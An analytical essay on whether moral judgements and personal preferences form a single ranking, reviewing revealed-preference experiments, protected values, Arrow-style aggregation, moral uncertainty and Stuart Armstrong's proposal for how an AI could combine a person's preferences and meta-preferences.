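The woman choosing between boxes of ornaments and the headache that lasts for billions of years are hypothetical examples. To find out whether real people's moral judgements form cycles (A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A), psychologists use a test that economists developed to study shoppers' choices.

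### How to catch someone in a circle

The test treats every choice as evidence about a ranking. If a person chooses A when she could have had B, A must be at least as good as B in her ranking. If she could also have had something plainly better than B, A must be strictly better than B. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of her choices shows that A is at least as good as Z, none of her choices shows that Z is strictly better than A.

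Two choices are enough to show that a person's choices don't fit a ranking. Suppose Maria twice has to divide 40 tokens between herself and a stranger. The first time, each token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she passes it on. The second time, each token is worth 1 point if she keeps it and 3 points if she passes it on.

| Occasion | If she keeps all 40 | If she passes on all 40 |
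| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 120 points for her, 0 for him | 0 points for her, 40 for him |
| Second | 40 points for her, 0 for him | 0 points for her, 120 for him |

Maria passes on everything the first time and keeps everything the second time.

1. On the first occasion, she ranks 40 points for him at least as high as 120 for herself. Since 120 for herself is better than 40 for herself, she must rank 40 for him above 40 for herself.
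2. On the second occasion, she ranks 40 for herself at least as high as 120 for him. Since 120 for him is better than 40 for him, she must rank 40 for herself above 40 for him.

No ranking can contain both results. Maria is generous when generosity costs a lot and achieves little, and selfish when it would be cheap and achieve a lot. (The argument assumes that more money for either person, with no less for the other, is an improvement.)

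The economist Hal Varian proved the converse, that if a person's choices from straight-line budgets like these never violate GARP, then some well-behaved ranking could have produced them all.

### Giving money away

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students make eight or eleven such divisions, including the two above. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out at ten cents a point.

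Of the 176 students, 158 never violated the axiom. Of the other 18, 14 would have passed after a vanishingly small change in their choices, and only three exceeded Andreoni and Miller's 5 per cent tolerance. For comparison, Andreoni and Miller simulated people choosing at random, of whom 78 per cent violated the axiom with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. They also built artificial students by mixing answers from different real ones, and most of those violated it too. So the real students' consistency doesn't come from everyone giving similar answers.

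The test was very easy for the forty students who kept every token every time, because those choices can't produce a circle. But 118 of the remaining 136 also passed, and their rankings differed. Twenty-five students always made the two payoffs equal. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which is roughly what someone with Harsanyi's ethical preferences would do. Most of the others fell somewhere between these patterns and pure selfishness.

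A few students didn't always treat more money as better. In the session with eleven budgets, 34 students also received fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Eight of them sometimes chose less than ten cents, mostly when the other person held far more tokens, which left both people with less money than they could have had. Four of the eight still made choices that fitted a ranking that penalises inequality, while the other four fitted no ranking that Andreoni and Miller considered.

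These results are good evidence that generous behaviour can follow a stable ranking. They are weaker evidence about moral judgement, because the students made choices but weren't asked what was right. Someone may share equally because she thinks fairness demands it, because she enjoys it, or because she would be embarrassed not to. The experiment therefore measured what Hausman calls total preferences.

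### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied the test directly to moral judgements. They asked 1,745 American adults about a war between two countries, one of which is certain to win. That country can fight on with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers, or bomb cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner, or do some of each. Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many soldiers each civilian death would save.

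Killing 2 million civilians saves 4 million soldiers in one scenario and 7 million in another. Someone who would kill all 2 million civilians in the first scenario but none in the second violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). In the first, she ranks saving 4 million soldiers at least as high as sparing the civilians, but in the second she ranks sparing the civilians at least as high as saving 7 million soldiers.

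Between 71 and 78 per cent of participants had no violations, depending on the version of the story. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152, and almost always produced at least one. Here too, anyone who spared every civilian in every scenario, or always saved the most lives, was certain to have no violations, and 367 people gave the same extreme answer throughout. The test was harder for people who sometimes chose a compromise, killing some civilians to save some soldiers, and between 58 and 64 per cent of them had no violations.

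#### A ranking that changes with the story

Each participant judged the 21 scenarios twice. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers by force. In the other version, either the soldiers were volunteers or the civilians had supported the war. Most participants (78 per cent) changed some of their answers between versions, nearly always towards protecting whichever group had less say in the matter.

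Guzmán and colleagues summarised the average answers with a formula for how right each option seems. In slightly simplified form, it is

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, and α is the weight on civilians. The estimated weight was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. For the scenario in which 2 million civilian deaths save 4 million soldiers, the formula gives these results:

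| Option | Basic version | Soldiers volunteered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare 2 million civilians, save no soldiers | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Spare 1 million civilians, save 2 million soldiers | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Spare no civilians, save 4 million soldiers | 1.25 | 0.89 |

The compromise comes first in both versions, but the two extremes swap places, so the average participant has a different ranking for each version of the story. A defender of the form claim can combine the two rankings into one by including the soldiers' consent in the description of each outcome, just as consequentializers include a broken promise.

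The study gives the scale claim only limited support. Participants traded one moral consideration against another at a fairly steady rate, but both were numbers of lives, and the scenarios supplied the figures. Participants didn't have to weigh different kinds of considerations, such as how much enjoyment makes up for a lie. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* also points out that real moral decisions don't come with an explicit schedule of figures.

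#### What produces the consistency?

Guzmán and colleagues think the mind has an unconscious system that weighs moral values and picks the option it judges most right. They contrast this with Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm rules out harming innocent people while slower reasoning counts the lives saved. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, calls it perhaps the most influential theory to come out of research on such dilemmas. Greene had suggested that the alarm's demands are absolute and can't be weighed against anything. If so, people should always give extreme answers, but 71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

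Greene replied in a letter that his theory doesn't deny that people can make compromise judgements. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the consistency of the compromises matters more than their existence. Simulated people who respond to the number of lives saved as participants did on average, but otherwise answer by chance, produce a median of 45 violations. Cosmides and colleagues also object that the version of the theory that allows compromises doesn't predict which one anyone will choose. That seems right, but it makes this version too vague to test, so the experiment hasn't refuted it.

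Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning can't explain the results, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But she could avoid this by always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. Her choices would be consistent wherever that option is available, because it has the highest product of the number of civilians spared and the number of soldiers saved. Not everyone can have followed this rule, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, the rule shows that a person's answers can fit a ranking perfectly even if she never consulted one.

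Passing the test also doesn't show that a person's ranking is complete. The participants had to pick one of the listed options, so somebody who thought two of them couldn't be compared still had to choose. If she chose consistently, her answers would look like those of someone who had compared everything.

### Refusing to trade

A participant who always spares every civilian still has a valid ranking, in which no number of soldiers outweighs a civilian. If people consistently refuse to trade civilians for soldiers, their refusals count against the scale claim but not the form claim.

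The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term "protected values" for values that people say they won't trade for anything, especially money. In *Protected Values* (1997), they found that such refusals tend to go with other attitudes, including indifference to quantity. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy natural forest, for example, may regard destroying a large area as no worse than destroying a small one. This judgement fits poorly with a ranking of outcomes, which would normally put the greater loss lower. The judgement makes more sense if the person is thinking about a rule against taking part in the destruction.

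Baron and Sarah Leshner then tested how firm the refusals are, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). People often dropped their refusal when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit, or after they had tried to think of cases in which the trade would be acceptable. They may have been exaggerating when they said "never" and had a rate of exchange all along. But the questions may also have changed their minds, just as Silk worried that asking Chip about gambles would give him a preference between ice creams that he didn't have before.

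Some people object to comparing certain values at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who has to choose between paying to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock called the first choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

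This fits Raz's view that refusing to put a price on some things is part of valuing them. It also makes experiments harder to interpret. If people lose respect by naming a rate, they have a reason not to reveal it, so we can't easily tell whether they have one. *Robots in the moral loop* also notes that people resist making some value comparisons explicitly.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by measuring trade-offs indirectly. According to *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, they typically subtract a person's questionnaire score for one moral concern, such as loyalty, from her score for another, such as fairness. Others ask how much money she would want to violate a single principle. She doesn't have to choose between loyalty and fairness in either method, so the first has the same weakness as the importance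 rankings of Rokeach and Schwartz.

#### Do sacred values use a different part of the brain?

If moral values and ordinary preferences were on one scale, we might expect the same parts of the brain to handle both. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms* (2010), Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people while they judged rescue dilemmas that varied in the number of lives at stake and the probability of saving them. Activity in some regions tracked a combination of the two, and those regions also respond to the expected value of money and other rewards.

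In *The Price of Your Soul*, Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they considered statements about themselves, on subjects from drinking tea to abortion, and later offered them real money to sign the opposite statement. The statements that people refused to disown at any price had produced more activity in regions that researchers associate with judging right and wrong and retrieving rules, but not in regions they associate with reward.

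The two studies are compatible, because people in one weighed numbers of lives, while the other examined values people wouldn't sell. Neither provides much evidence about whether values, preferences and moral judgements share one form as rankings. A brain region can be active for many reasons, so shared activity doesn't prove that two judgements use a common unit. People could also rank options in both preferences and morality even if the brain stored preferences and moral rules in entirely separate places.

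### When may you jump the queue?

The war study asked people to pick the best option, which already required a comparison. Most moral judgements are only about whether something is acceptable. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied judgements of this kind. They kept data from 301 people, who read about somebody wanting to skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom and answered yes or no to whether this was acceptable. The 25 scenarios included a customer who needs to replace a dropped soup spoon, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and a customer who just wants a sandwich.

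The share of people who said yes to jumping the queue varied gradually from one scenario to the next, and no simple rule predicted the answers. If everyone had followed the rule "Don't jump the queue", they would all have said no in every scenario. Under the rule "You may jump it if you don't want what everyone else is queuing for", they would all have said yes in some scenarios and no in the others.

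These shares describe the group, so they don't show that any one person ranks the reasons for queue-jumping from best to worst. If each person followed a different strict rule, the group's answers would look gradual even though nobody was ranking anything. To rule this out, we would need to know how each person's answers fitted together, which GARP tests.

Participants also rated how well off each person in the queue would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped it. Their ratings of what would happen if everyone did it correlated most strongly with whether they found the act acceptable. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people ask "What if everyone did this?" when deciding whether to make an exception, which resembles Hare's requirement that moral judgements be universal. The outcome people seem to care about most is therefore imaginary, so a ranking of actual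 outcomes, such as the short delay this customer would cause, would leave it out.

Awad and colleagues nevertheless represent the judgements as preferences. They adapt a method for recording conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. For each situation, their model ranks "let him jump the queue" above or below "don't let him", but it doesn't compare options from different situations. Such a ranking can fit any pattern of yes and no answers, but like Dietrich and List's full descriptions of options, it can't by itself predict what people will say about a new excuse. The model's predictions have to come from the ratings, such as those of how things would go if everyone did it.

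### Judging one thing and doing another

If a person's answers to one kind of question pass GARP, a single ranking could have produced them. That ranking may not produce her other choices, and experiments that test both suggest that it often doesn't.

Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save more people. After each dilemma, the students answered "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" On average, they accepted the sacrifice 43 per cent of the time but said they would carry it out 51 per cent of the time. The difference depended on who the victim was.

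| Victim | Acceptable | Would do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent, child, brother or sister | 38% | 30% |
| More distant relative | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Unknown person | 50% | 58% |

The first and last rows differ in whether they suggest inconsistency. Someone who thinks it acceptable to sacrifice her brother but wouldn't do it may still be consistent, since an acceptable act may be optional. But with unknown victims, the students said they would do it more often than they said it was acceptable. So in at least 8 per cent of answers, a student said she would do something she had just called unacceptable. That is close to weakness of will, although these students expected to break their own rule to save more lives rather than for their own pleasure.

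In the regressions that Tassy and colleagues report, saving more people moved judgement and choice in the same direction and by about the same amount, although they deny the effect in their abstract. A close relationship with the victim affected choice more than judgement. In a later study of a triage decision, *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, making the sacrifice more plausible as a way of saving people also changed what participants would do but not what they judged right. Tassy and colleagues add that, in their earlier work, disrupting an area at the front of the brain with magnetic pulses altered judgements about such dilemmas but not choices.

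This evidence supports the conclusion from the smoker example that judging and choosing may need two rankings. But people who answer "Would you?" are only predicting what they would do, and they can be wrong.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had participants choose between giving an electric shock to one mouse and letting five other mice receive it. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Others only imagined the same situation, and they were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone. The 208 participants had also answered standard dilemmas about sacrificing people. Those answers predicted some of what people thought and felt about the decision, but not what they did with the real mice.

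The failure to predict is less damaging than it sounds, because a person may sensibly apply different principles to killing humans and to shocking mice. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier studies had already compared real and hypothetical dilemmas, and that this study changed both the victims and the harm. The difference between responses to real and imagined mice is harder to explain away, since the options were the same. Either people rank the options differently when they can see the cages, or they don't know their own ranking well enough to report it.

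*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an older experiment in which participants met a person in distress and could help only by disrupting the experiment. Although 57 per cent didn't help, 72 per cent said in an interview afterwards that helping was the right thing to do, so at least 29 per cent said this without having helped. The article suggests that those who didn't help judged at that moment that it was right not to, and judged differently later. The usual interpretation is that they acted against their judgement.

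That may well be true of some of the people who walked past. But if it were true of all of them, nobody could ever act against her moral judgement, and we could not learn from the interview what people had thought at the time. An experimenter could separate the two explanations only by asking people what was right while they were still deciding, and the question itself might make them stop and help.

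## Can moral and personal rankings be combined into one?

If the people who walked past judged that they ought to stop, each had a moral ranking that conflicted with their personal ranking. Someone in that position has to combine the two to decide what to do all things considered. The form claim includes both rankings but no way to combine them, as a choice between two options shows.

| Option | Personal score | Moral score | Sum | Moral score doubled | New sum |
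| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Doubling the moral scores changes the winner from A to B, even though it only changes the unit of those scores, as multiplying them by ten did for Maria's three evenings. The zero points don't matter, because adding 100 to both moral scores would raise both sums equally. The only thing missing is how much a moral unit is worth in personal units. A wins if it is worth less than 10/6, or about 1.67, and B wins if it is worth more. The scale claim needs this number, or at least a rough range for it.

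We could try to infer the rate from people's choices, but choices may show the rate people use without showing the rate they think they should use. Someone who picks A presumably values a moral unit at no more than 1.67 personal units. The smoker's choice also reveals a rate, but he thinks that rate is wrong.

### Combining only the order

Perhaps we could avoid the missing number by using only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that if two rankings never conflict, we can put X above Y whenever either of them does. If they conflict about two options, we could call those options equal, but then the combined relation isn't transitive even for Maria's three evenings. Her preferences and her moral ranking conflict about the concert and the visit, and about the visit and staying at home, so both pairs tie. Transitivity would require the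 concert to tie with staying at home too, but the concert ranks higher because she prefers it and morality is neutral between them.

The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that the trouble is general. According to the encyclopedia, no rule for deriving total preferences from single-aspect preferences can satisfy four plausible conditions and always produce a complete and transitive ranking. Their work draws on a theorem about groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces as Kenneth Arrow's answer to a question about collective decisions. Arrow asked which procedures can turn several people's preferences into one social ranking. Here are his conditions restated for one person with a personal and a moral ranking of at least three options:

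1. The rule works for any pair of complete and transitive rankings.
2. If both rankings put X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
3. The combined order of X and Y depends only on how each ranking orders X and Y.
4. Neither ranking wins every conflict.

With two rankings, it takes only a few steps to see why no rule meets all four.

1. Suppose Maria personally prefers the concert to the visit, morality favours the visit, and the combined ranking puts the concert first. By the third condition, it must do so whenever her rankings disagree about these two options in this way.
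2. Now let her personal ranking be concert ≻ visit ≻ home, and her moral ranking visit ≻ home ≻ concert. The combined ranking puts the concert above the visit, as before. It also puts the visit above home, because both rankings do.
3. By transitivity, it puts the concert above home. Her rankings conflict about that pair too, so the personal ranking has won again.
4. By rearranging the options in similar ways, we can extend this to every pair. The personal ranking wins every conflict, which violates the fourth condition.

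If the first step had produced a tie in the combined ranking, the third step would still follow. The personal ranking would then win every conflict, including the one assumed to be a tie. If morality had won in the first step, it would always win by the same reasoning.

Someone could reject the first condition, since Maria only needs to combine the one pair of rankings she has at the time. She can write down a combined ranking for tonight, but she would have no rule to follow when her tastes changed.

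The third condition looks more vulnerable. It prevents the rule from depending on whether Maria prefers the concert slightly or enormously, and most people would want to know that. If we drop the condition, we can give each ranking a utility function and add the functions with suitable weights. Adding them assumes that an option's value in one respect doesn't depend on how it does in the others. We also need the weights, so we still have to find the missing number.

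### Letting morality always win

The remaining possibility is to give up the fourth condition and let morality win every conflict. We compare options morally first and use personal preference only to break ties. This is called a lexical, or lexicographic, ranking. Maria's combined ranking is visit ≻ concert ≻ home. It is complete and transitive, and she doesn't need a rate of exchange to construct it.

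A ranking that always puts morality first is very demanding. If phoning a lonely uncle is always a little better morally than listening to music, Maria can't listen to music while he is awake. A milder version removes only the options that are morally wrong and lets her choose among the rest as she likes. This seems closer to what people mean by putting morality first, but it depends on a distinction between required and permitted acts, which a moral ranking doesn't contain.

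The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that a lexical ranking may have no utility function. For example, none exists if moral and personal scores can each be any real number from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible.

1. Take any moral score *m*. The option with moral score *m* and personal score 1 ranks above the option with moral score *m* and personal score 0. The function must therefore leave a gap between their utilities, and every such gap contains a fraction.
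2. If one option has a higher moral score than another, it ranks above it whatever their personal scores. So the gap for a higher moral score lies wholly above the gap for a lower one, and the two gaps have no fraction in common.
3. There would then be a different fraction for every moral score. This is impossible, because we can put all the fractions in an infinite list, but no list contains every real number from 0 to 1.

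The last step requires uncountably many options, meaning more than any list could contain. The Stanford entry on preferences cites Debreu for the claim that even a finite set can have a complete and transitive ranking without a utility function, but this is a mistake, because we can always number the places in a finite ranking. (The same entry later says that *all* complete and transitive rankings have utility functions, which Debreu's example refutes.)

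On a finite list of options, absolute priority for morality may give the same ranking as a high exchange rate between moral and personal scores. If personal scores run from 0 to 10 and moral scores are whole numbers, multiplying the moral score by 11 and adding the personal score gives exactly the lexical order. The two differ under risk. Suppose Maria can gain 1 personal unit by accepting a one-in-twenty chance of losing 1 moral unit. At a rate of 11 to 1, the expected moral loss is equivalent to 11/20 = 0.55 personal units, which is less than the 1 she gains, so she accepts. If morality has absolute priority, she refuses, even if the chance is one in a million. By the same reasoning, she would refuse to drive to a concert because of the small chance of injuring a stranger. People who say that morality always comes first therefore probably have in mind a high exchange rate or a rule that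 ignores small risks.

### Lessons from uncertainty about morality

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what someone should do if she is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) say the method should depend on how much information the theories provide. When the theories have scores in a common unit, we can weight each theory's score by the person's credence in it and add the results. Without such scores, MacAskill and colleagues think she should use a different method.

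For theories that only rank options, the chapter *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy* recommends a voting rule called the Borda rule. It rejects the simpler proposal of following whichever theory one finds most likely. In one version of the Borda rule, an option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Suppose Maria gives 60 per cent credence to a theory that ranks three options A ≻ B ≻ C, and 40 per cent to one that ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A.

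| Option | First theory | Second theory | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

B wins, although the more likely theory ranks A first. But if C is no longer available, A's total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and B's is −0.2, so A wins. The rule violates Arrow's third condition because the order of A and B depends on where C ranks. It treats the number of options between two others as a measure of how far apart they are, so splitting one option into several similar ones can change the result.

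If each theory's scores also measure the relative sizes of the gaps between options, we can rescale them so that every theory's scores are equally spread out. MacAskill and colleagues discuss one such method, variance voting. If there are only two options and two equally weighted rankings disagree about them, this method always gives a tie, whatever the original scores. A moral ranking that compares a white lie with the truth would have as much influence as one that compares murder with leaving someone alone. Rescaling over a much larger set of options avoids this result, but then how much a moral difference counts against a personal one depends on which options we include.

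Maria's problem is in one way harder than the problem about theories. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of one theory and 40 per cent sure of another can at least use those probabilities to weight them. Maria thinks that her enjoyment and morality both matter, and she can't use probabilities to work out how much each matters.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing theories, including the Borda rule, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than the opposite series. Similarly, if Maria lets each ranking decide in turn without comparing them, her choices can be worse by both rankings than the opposite choices. Suppose she follows morality on Monday and her own preferences on Tuesday.

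| Day | Choice | Personal gain | Moral gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Follow morality | 0 | 1 |
| Monday | Follow preference | 10 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Follow morality | 0 | 10 |
| Tuesday | Follow preference | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a woman gives up a wonderful concert to do someone a trivial favour, and then neglects a friend in serious trouble for a slightly nicer cup of tea. Together, these choices gain her 1 personal unit and 1 moral unit. The opposite choices would have given her 10 of each, so we can tell she chose badly without a common unit. No fixed rate of exchange between personal and moral gains would have led to both of her choices. This is a good reason for her to keep the rate roughly constant, but it doesn't tell her which rate to use, since any rate between 1/10 and 10 would have led her to the better choice both times.

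### Armstrong's method

Armstrong tries to get the rate from the person herself rather than from her behaviour, because of a result he proved with Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as depending on both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into choices. If Maria visits the hospital, she may want the visit most and choose well. She may also want it least and always choose what she wants least, or want nothing and act from fixed habits.

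All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Looking for the simplest one doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be. The true one has to describe all the ways in which people make mistakes, so it is probably more complicated. Someone therefore has to bring in an assumption that the behaviour doesn't supply. (The same goes for people who pass GARP. A ranking could have produced their choices, but so could the reverse ranking in somebody who always picks the worst option.)

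Armstrong's assumption is that a person's preferences are the comparisons she makes in her mental models, such as when she pictures being rich and being poor and likes the first better. He admits that we choose to define preferences this way and that nothing in the world forces us to. An AI system would then combine them roughly as follows:

1. It identifies her single-aspect preferences, using only questions about situations close to her own, because long or strange questions may create preferences that she didn't have.
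2. It gives each one a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it, and extends it to situations she hasn't considered.
3. It puts the results on comparable scales and adds them up.
4. It lets her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Strong meta-preferences about the method can also change the method.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* seeks only an adequate answer, not the one correct answer. An adequate answer avoids disasters, as judged by the person's current values, and lets each of her strong values have a strong influence unless her other values oppose it.

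#### Bacon or slimness

The example in that post is somebody who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Both preferences start with an illustrative weight of 0.6.

| How often she eats bacon | Bacon score | Slimness score | Total with equal weights | Total with bacon's weight cut to 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sometimes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

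With equal weights, she should eat bacon sometimes. Suppose she also thinks short-term pleasures should count for less. This meta-preference has a weight of 0.8 and endorses her liking for bacon to degree −0.5. It lowers the weight of that liking by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, so she should give up bacon.

Armstrong distinguishes rejecting a preference from holding the opposite one. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" doesn't want to be fat. Her remark can reduce the weighting of her preference for slimness to zero, but it can't make it negative.

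Liposuction complicates the example. If she always eats bacon and has liposuction, she scores 1 on both counts, and her total with equal weights is 1.2, higher than in any row of the table. But she may never have considered whether she objects to liposuction. Armstrong imagines that she would oppose it if somebody introduced it as a way for lazy people to cheat, and welcome it if they introduced it as a way for efficient people to optimise. He proposes that the AI estimate what she would think in futures where she considers the matter without undue influence, and average the results. He says that defining those futures is vitally important and still to be done. Most of the difficulty lies there too, because any introduction to liposuction has to be worded somehow, and the wording could affect her judgement.

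#### Where "moral" comes in

Moral preferences get their extra weight through the fourth step. In *“Moral” as a preference label*, Armstrong first describes the priority of moral preferences as something people believe in, and then corrects himself and calls it a meta-preference. (A cognitivist would say that he was right the first time.)

In the choice between A and B, a meta-preference that doubles the moral scores makes B win. So according to Armstrong, the missing number exists as a fact about the person. This could vindicate a modest version of the scale claim, in which each person has her own rate and no rate has to be the correct one.

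But a meta-preference that moral considerations should count for more leaves open how much more. If it multiplies B's moral score by 1.5, B gets 9 and still loses to A. The AI also has to decide how strong the meta-preference is compared with the preferences it adjusts, so the problem of units recurs at the level of meta-preferences. In the post on bacon, Armstrong mentions the issue of normalising rewards but sets it aside, and that is the issue in comparing A and B. His method therefore describes what a solution would look like more than it provides one.

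### Sen's rankings of rankings

According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought Harsanyi's separation of ethical from subjective preferences was an advance, but objected that it gives us no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed that people also rank their possible rankings, and wanted these rankings of rankings "to express our moral judgments".

He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is better for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose Maria and Joseph share a well during a drought, and each can save water or waste it. Three of the rankings that Maria could act on are:

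- Self-interest: her best outcome is that she wastes water while Joseph saves it, followed by both saving, both wasting, and only her saving.
- Reciprocity: the same, except that both saving comes first.
- Devotion: any outcome in which she saves is better than any in which she wastes.

If both act on self-interest, both waste water, because wasting is better for each whatever the other does. Each then gets their third choice when they could have had their second. If both act on reciprocity and trust each other, or both act on devotion, both save water and do better even by their self-interested rankings. So Maria may judge that devotion is the morally best ranking to act on, reciprocity the next best and self-interest the worst, although self-interest still describes what she would enjoy. Sen (1974) used rankings of rankings in this way in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*.

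Sen's proposal needs no unit, because it only ranks whole rankings. It also captures the judgement that reciprocity is a respectable second best for someone who can't manage devotion, which a single moral ranking would miss. But Maria's ranking of rankings is itself a moral judgement, so it doesn't settle how far she should follow morality against her own interests. Armstrong's meta-preferences are supposed to settle that, so they need numbers.

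In a sense, both proposals keep the form claim, since a ranking of rankings is still a ranking, though of different items. Three evenings have thirteen possible complete rankings, counting ties, and Maria's moral view would have to compare some of those rankings as well as the evenings themselves.

### What the label adds

Armstrong's method depends on knowing which preferences a person labels "moral", and her ranking of the options doesn't include this information. Suppose Maria and Carla both choose between steak and lentils. Both give steak 10 for taste and lentils 6 because no animal has to die. Both also think that moral considerations should count double. Maria regards the animal's death as a moral matter, so lentils win by 12 to 10. Carla is merely squeamish about it, so steak wins by 10 to 6. Their single-aspect rankings and scores are the same, but they should eat different things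 because only Maria labels her concern about the animal "moral".

So preferences and morals can't be entirely the same thing at the object level, where people evaluate things in the world. Armstrong could reply that the label "moral" belongs to the meta level. But if "moral" just means "what I want to count for more", then the meta-preference that moral considerations should count for more has no content and can't help the AI identify them, so the label has to mean something else. Blackburn's account would work, since Maria might mind if other people didn't care about the animal, while Carla wouldn't.

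Armstrong expects the boundary between moral and personal preferences to be blurred. Many people have almost moral feelings about films and music, and he thinks the method should give similar results whether or not it counts "everyone should know their own history" as moral. That seems reasonable for weak preferences near the boundary, but for many people eating meat is also there, and some of them feel strongly about it.

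One reader of his post suggested that much of morality concerns how to combine different people's values. Freedom of speech, for example, is a norm for cases where one person wants to say something that another doesn't want said. The reader thought that an AI couldn't learn such principles by observing a single person. That claim is too strong, because Maria can have a view about free speech, and an AI might be able to learn it from her mental models. But her view would be about how much weight her own preferences should get relative to Joseph's, and we can't determine whether Joseph should accept it by adding up her preferences.

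A person's meta-preferences can also be bad. Someone may think that morality is for the weak and should count for nothing. Armstrong accepts that the method would then produce a selfish or bigoted result, because it is meant to describe that person's values. This is consistent, but it means we can't use the method to work out how much weight morality *ought* to have.

### When meta-preferences collide

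Meta-preferences may also conflict with each other. Suppose Maria wants a simple moral system, with weight 0.6, and wants to keep all her values, with weight 0.4. Each meta-preference rejects the other to degree −1.

Armstrong's procedure goes through the preferences in some order and lets each one adjust the weights of only those that come later, with no weight falling below zero. It then averages the results over all possible orders.

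| Order | Weight of simplicity | Weight of keeping everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity first | 0.6 | 0 (from 0.4 − 0.6) |
| Keeping everything first | 0.2 (from 0.6 − 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This prevents endless loops, and Armstrong also sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero. He says the mathematics offers no real insight. A different rule, such as following only the stronger meta-preference, would be just as consistent but would give different weights.

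Other preferences don't fit the procedure at all. Some people strongly prefer following total utilitarianism completely to following it 99.99 per cent of the way, so a weighted sum that gives any weight to other values can't satisfy them. The meta-preference "all simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it applies to itself. Many people would reject any values a machine calculated for them, just because they object to having a machine work out what they want. Armstrong isn't sure how to resolve this last case, or whether it matters much. He suggests that if someone would object equally to every answer, we may as well ignore the objection.

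### Is a utility function the right result?

Several readers of Armstrong's proposals doubted that the result should be a utility function. One gave the example of wanting a robot to accept correction, which is a preference about how the robot makes decisions. A utility function over states of the world can express this preference only after several conversions, each of which may introduce errors. Another reader valued conscious experiences but did not know how to extend that preference to every possible physical system, because he couldn't tell which ones have minds.

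Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from being utility functions. He still constructs one because he thinks utility functions are less likely to change when an AI modifies itself, and easier to transfer from one situation to another. These may be good practical reasons for an engineer, but they don't show that a person's moral and personal rankings already form a single scale. A utility function will also rank Maria's two careers, even if she thinks neither is better and they aren't equally good.

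He also doubts that addition suits every preference. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests something close to taking the lowest score, so that great success in one respect can't make up for complete failure in another. If we simply take the lowest score, A (10 and 0) and B (0 and 6) both get 0, and a compromise that scores 4 on both beats them. But comparing a personal 4 with a moral 4 requires a common zero as well as a common unit, while adding requires only a common unit.

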